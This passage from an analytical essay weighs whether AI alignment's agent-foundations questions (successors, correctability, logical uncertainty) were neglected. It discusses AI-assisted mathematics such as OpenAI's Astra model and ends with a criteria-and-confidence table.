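The behaviour of current models gives this view some support. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". Carlsmith argues that an AI with strange motives could still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. If so, people may be able to do without a general theory of what an ideal agent would do.

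But the questions still make sense after a small change. If we drop the assumption that trust requires formal proof, we can ask what evidence would justify trusting a system that is better than its supervisors at the work they are checking. Any reasoner with limited time faces uncertainty about calculations, so that problem doesn't depend on ideal agents.

Defenders of agent foundations also say that they study ideal agents as a method, much as physicists study extreme energies to learn about ordinary matter. This is reasonable, although physicists can usually point to a tested prediction. A better argument is that the old questions are becoming practical. AI agents already carry out some alignment research, so the problem of relying on one system to make another safe is no longer hypothetical. Hubinger remains very worried about future models, even though he thinks well of present ones.

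On balance, experience with language models has dissolved some narrow versions of these questions, particularly those about agents that reason only by proof, but not the broader versions.

### Are formal problems now cheap to reopen?

If the remaining questions are mathematical, AI may soon answer them regardless of what alignment researchers work on. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science whose main results had not been improved for at least a decade. Willison (2026) reports that each solution cost less than $2,000, but notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems the model failed to solve. Even if nine attempts had failed for every success, each solved problem would have cost under $20,000, much less than a researcher's annual salary.

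Other models could also solve at least one of the ten open mathematics problems that OpenAI's Astra solved, once people pointed them at it. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that often the only barrier is "asking the right question". That is encouraging for shelved problems that someone has already stated exactly, such as the tradeoff in *Logical Induction* between a logical inductor's running time and how quickly its prices settle.

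Many of the older questions are not in that form. Garrabrant and colleagues also wanted a good account of reasoning about impossible situations, such as what would follow if a proven theorem were false. The hard part is saying what a good account would be, and a proof checker can't help with that. *Pre-paradigmatic* explains that many of Dovetail's problems are about removing confusion or finding definitions. AI systems might become good at this too, but success at proving theorems is weak evidence that they are.

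Nobody seems to have published a systematic attempt to run the open problems of agent foundations through an AI model that is strong at mathematics. The nearest example is *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a post from the MATS research training programme, whose author developed the mathematics with substantial help from AI. It studies agents that reach bad outcomes because they fail to cooperate with their future selves, which is related to the problem of successors but not the same. A systematic attempt would probably take few resources, so if none appears, that would be evidence that the field has stopped asking these questions.

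### Criteria, evidence and confidence

| Criterion | Present evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The question was legitimate | MIRI's 2014 agenda included all three questions, and work on mathematical uncertainty goes back to at least 1950 | High |
| 2. There was an accepted answer | Mathematical uncertainty: yes, in principle, from 2016. Successors and correctability: partial results only | High for the first, moderate for the others |
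| 3. The field stopped asking without good reason | Mathematical uncertainty: no, it moved to the study of neural networks. Successors: mostly neglected in its general form. Correctability: partly moved into experiments | Moderate for the first, low for the others |
| 4. The field still recognises the problem | Models give inconsistent probabilities, researchers test their response to shutdown, and AI systems help with alignment research | High |
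| 5. The loss was costly | Possible delay in training models to be consistent; no clear harm yet from neglecting successors or the theory of correctability | Low |
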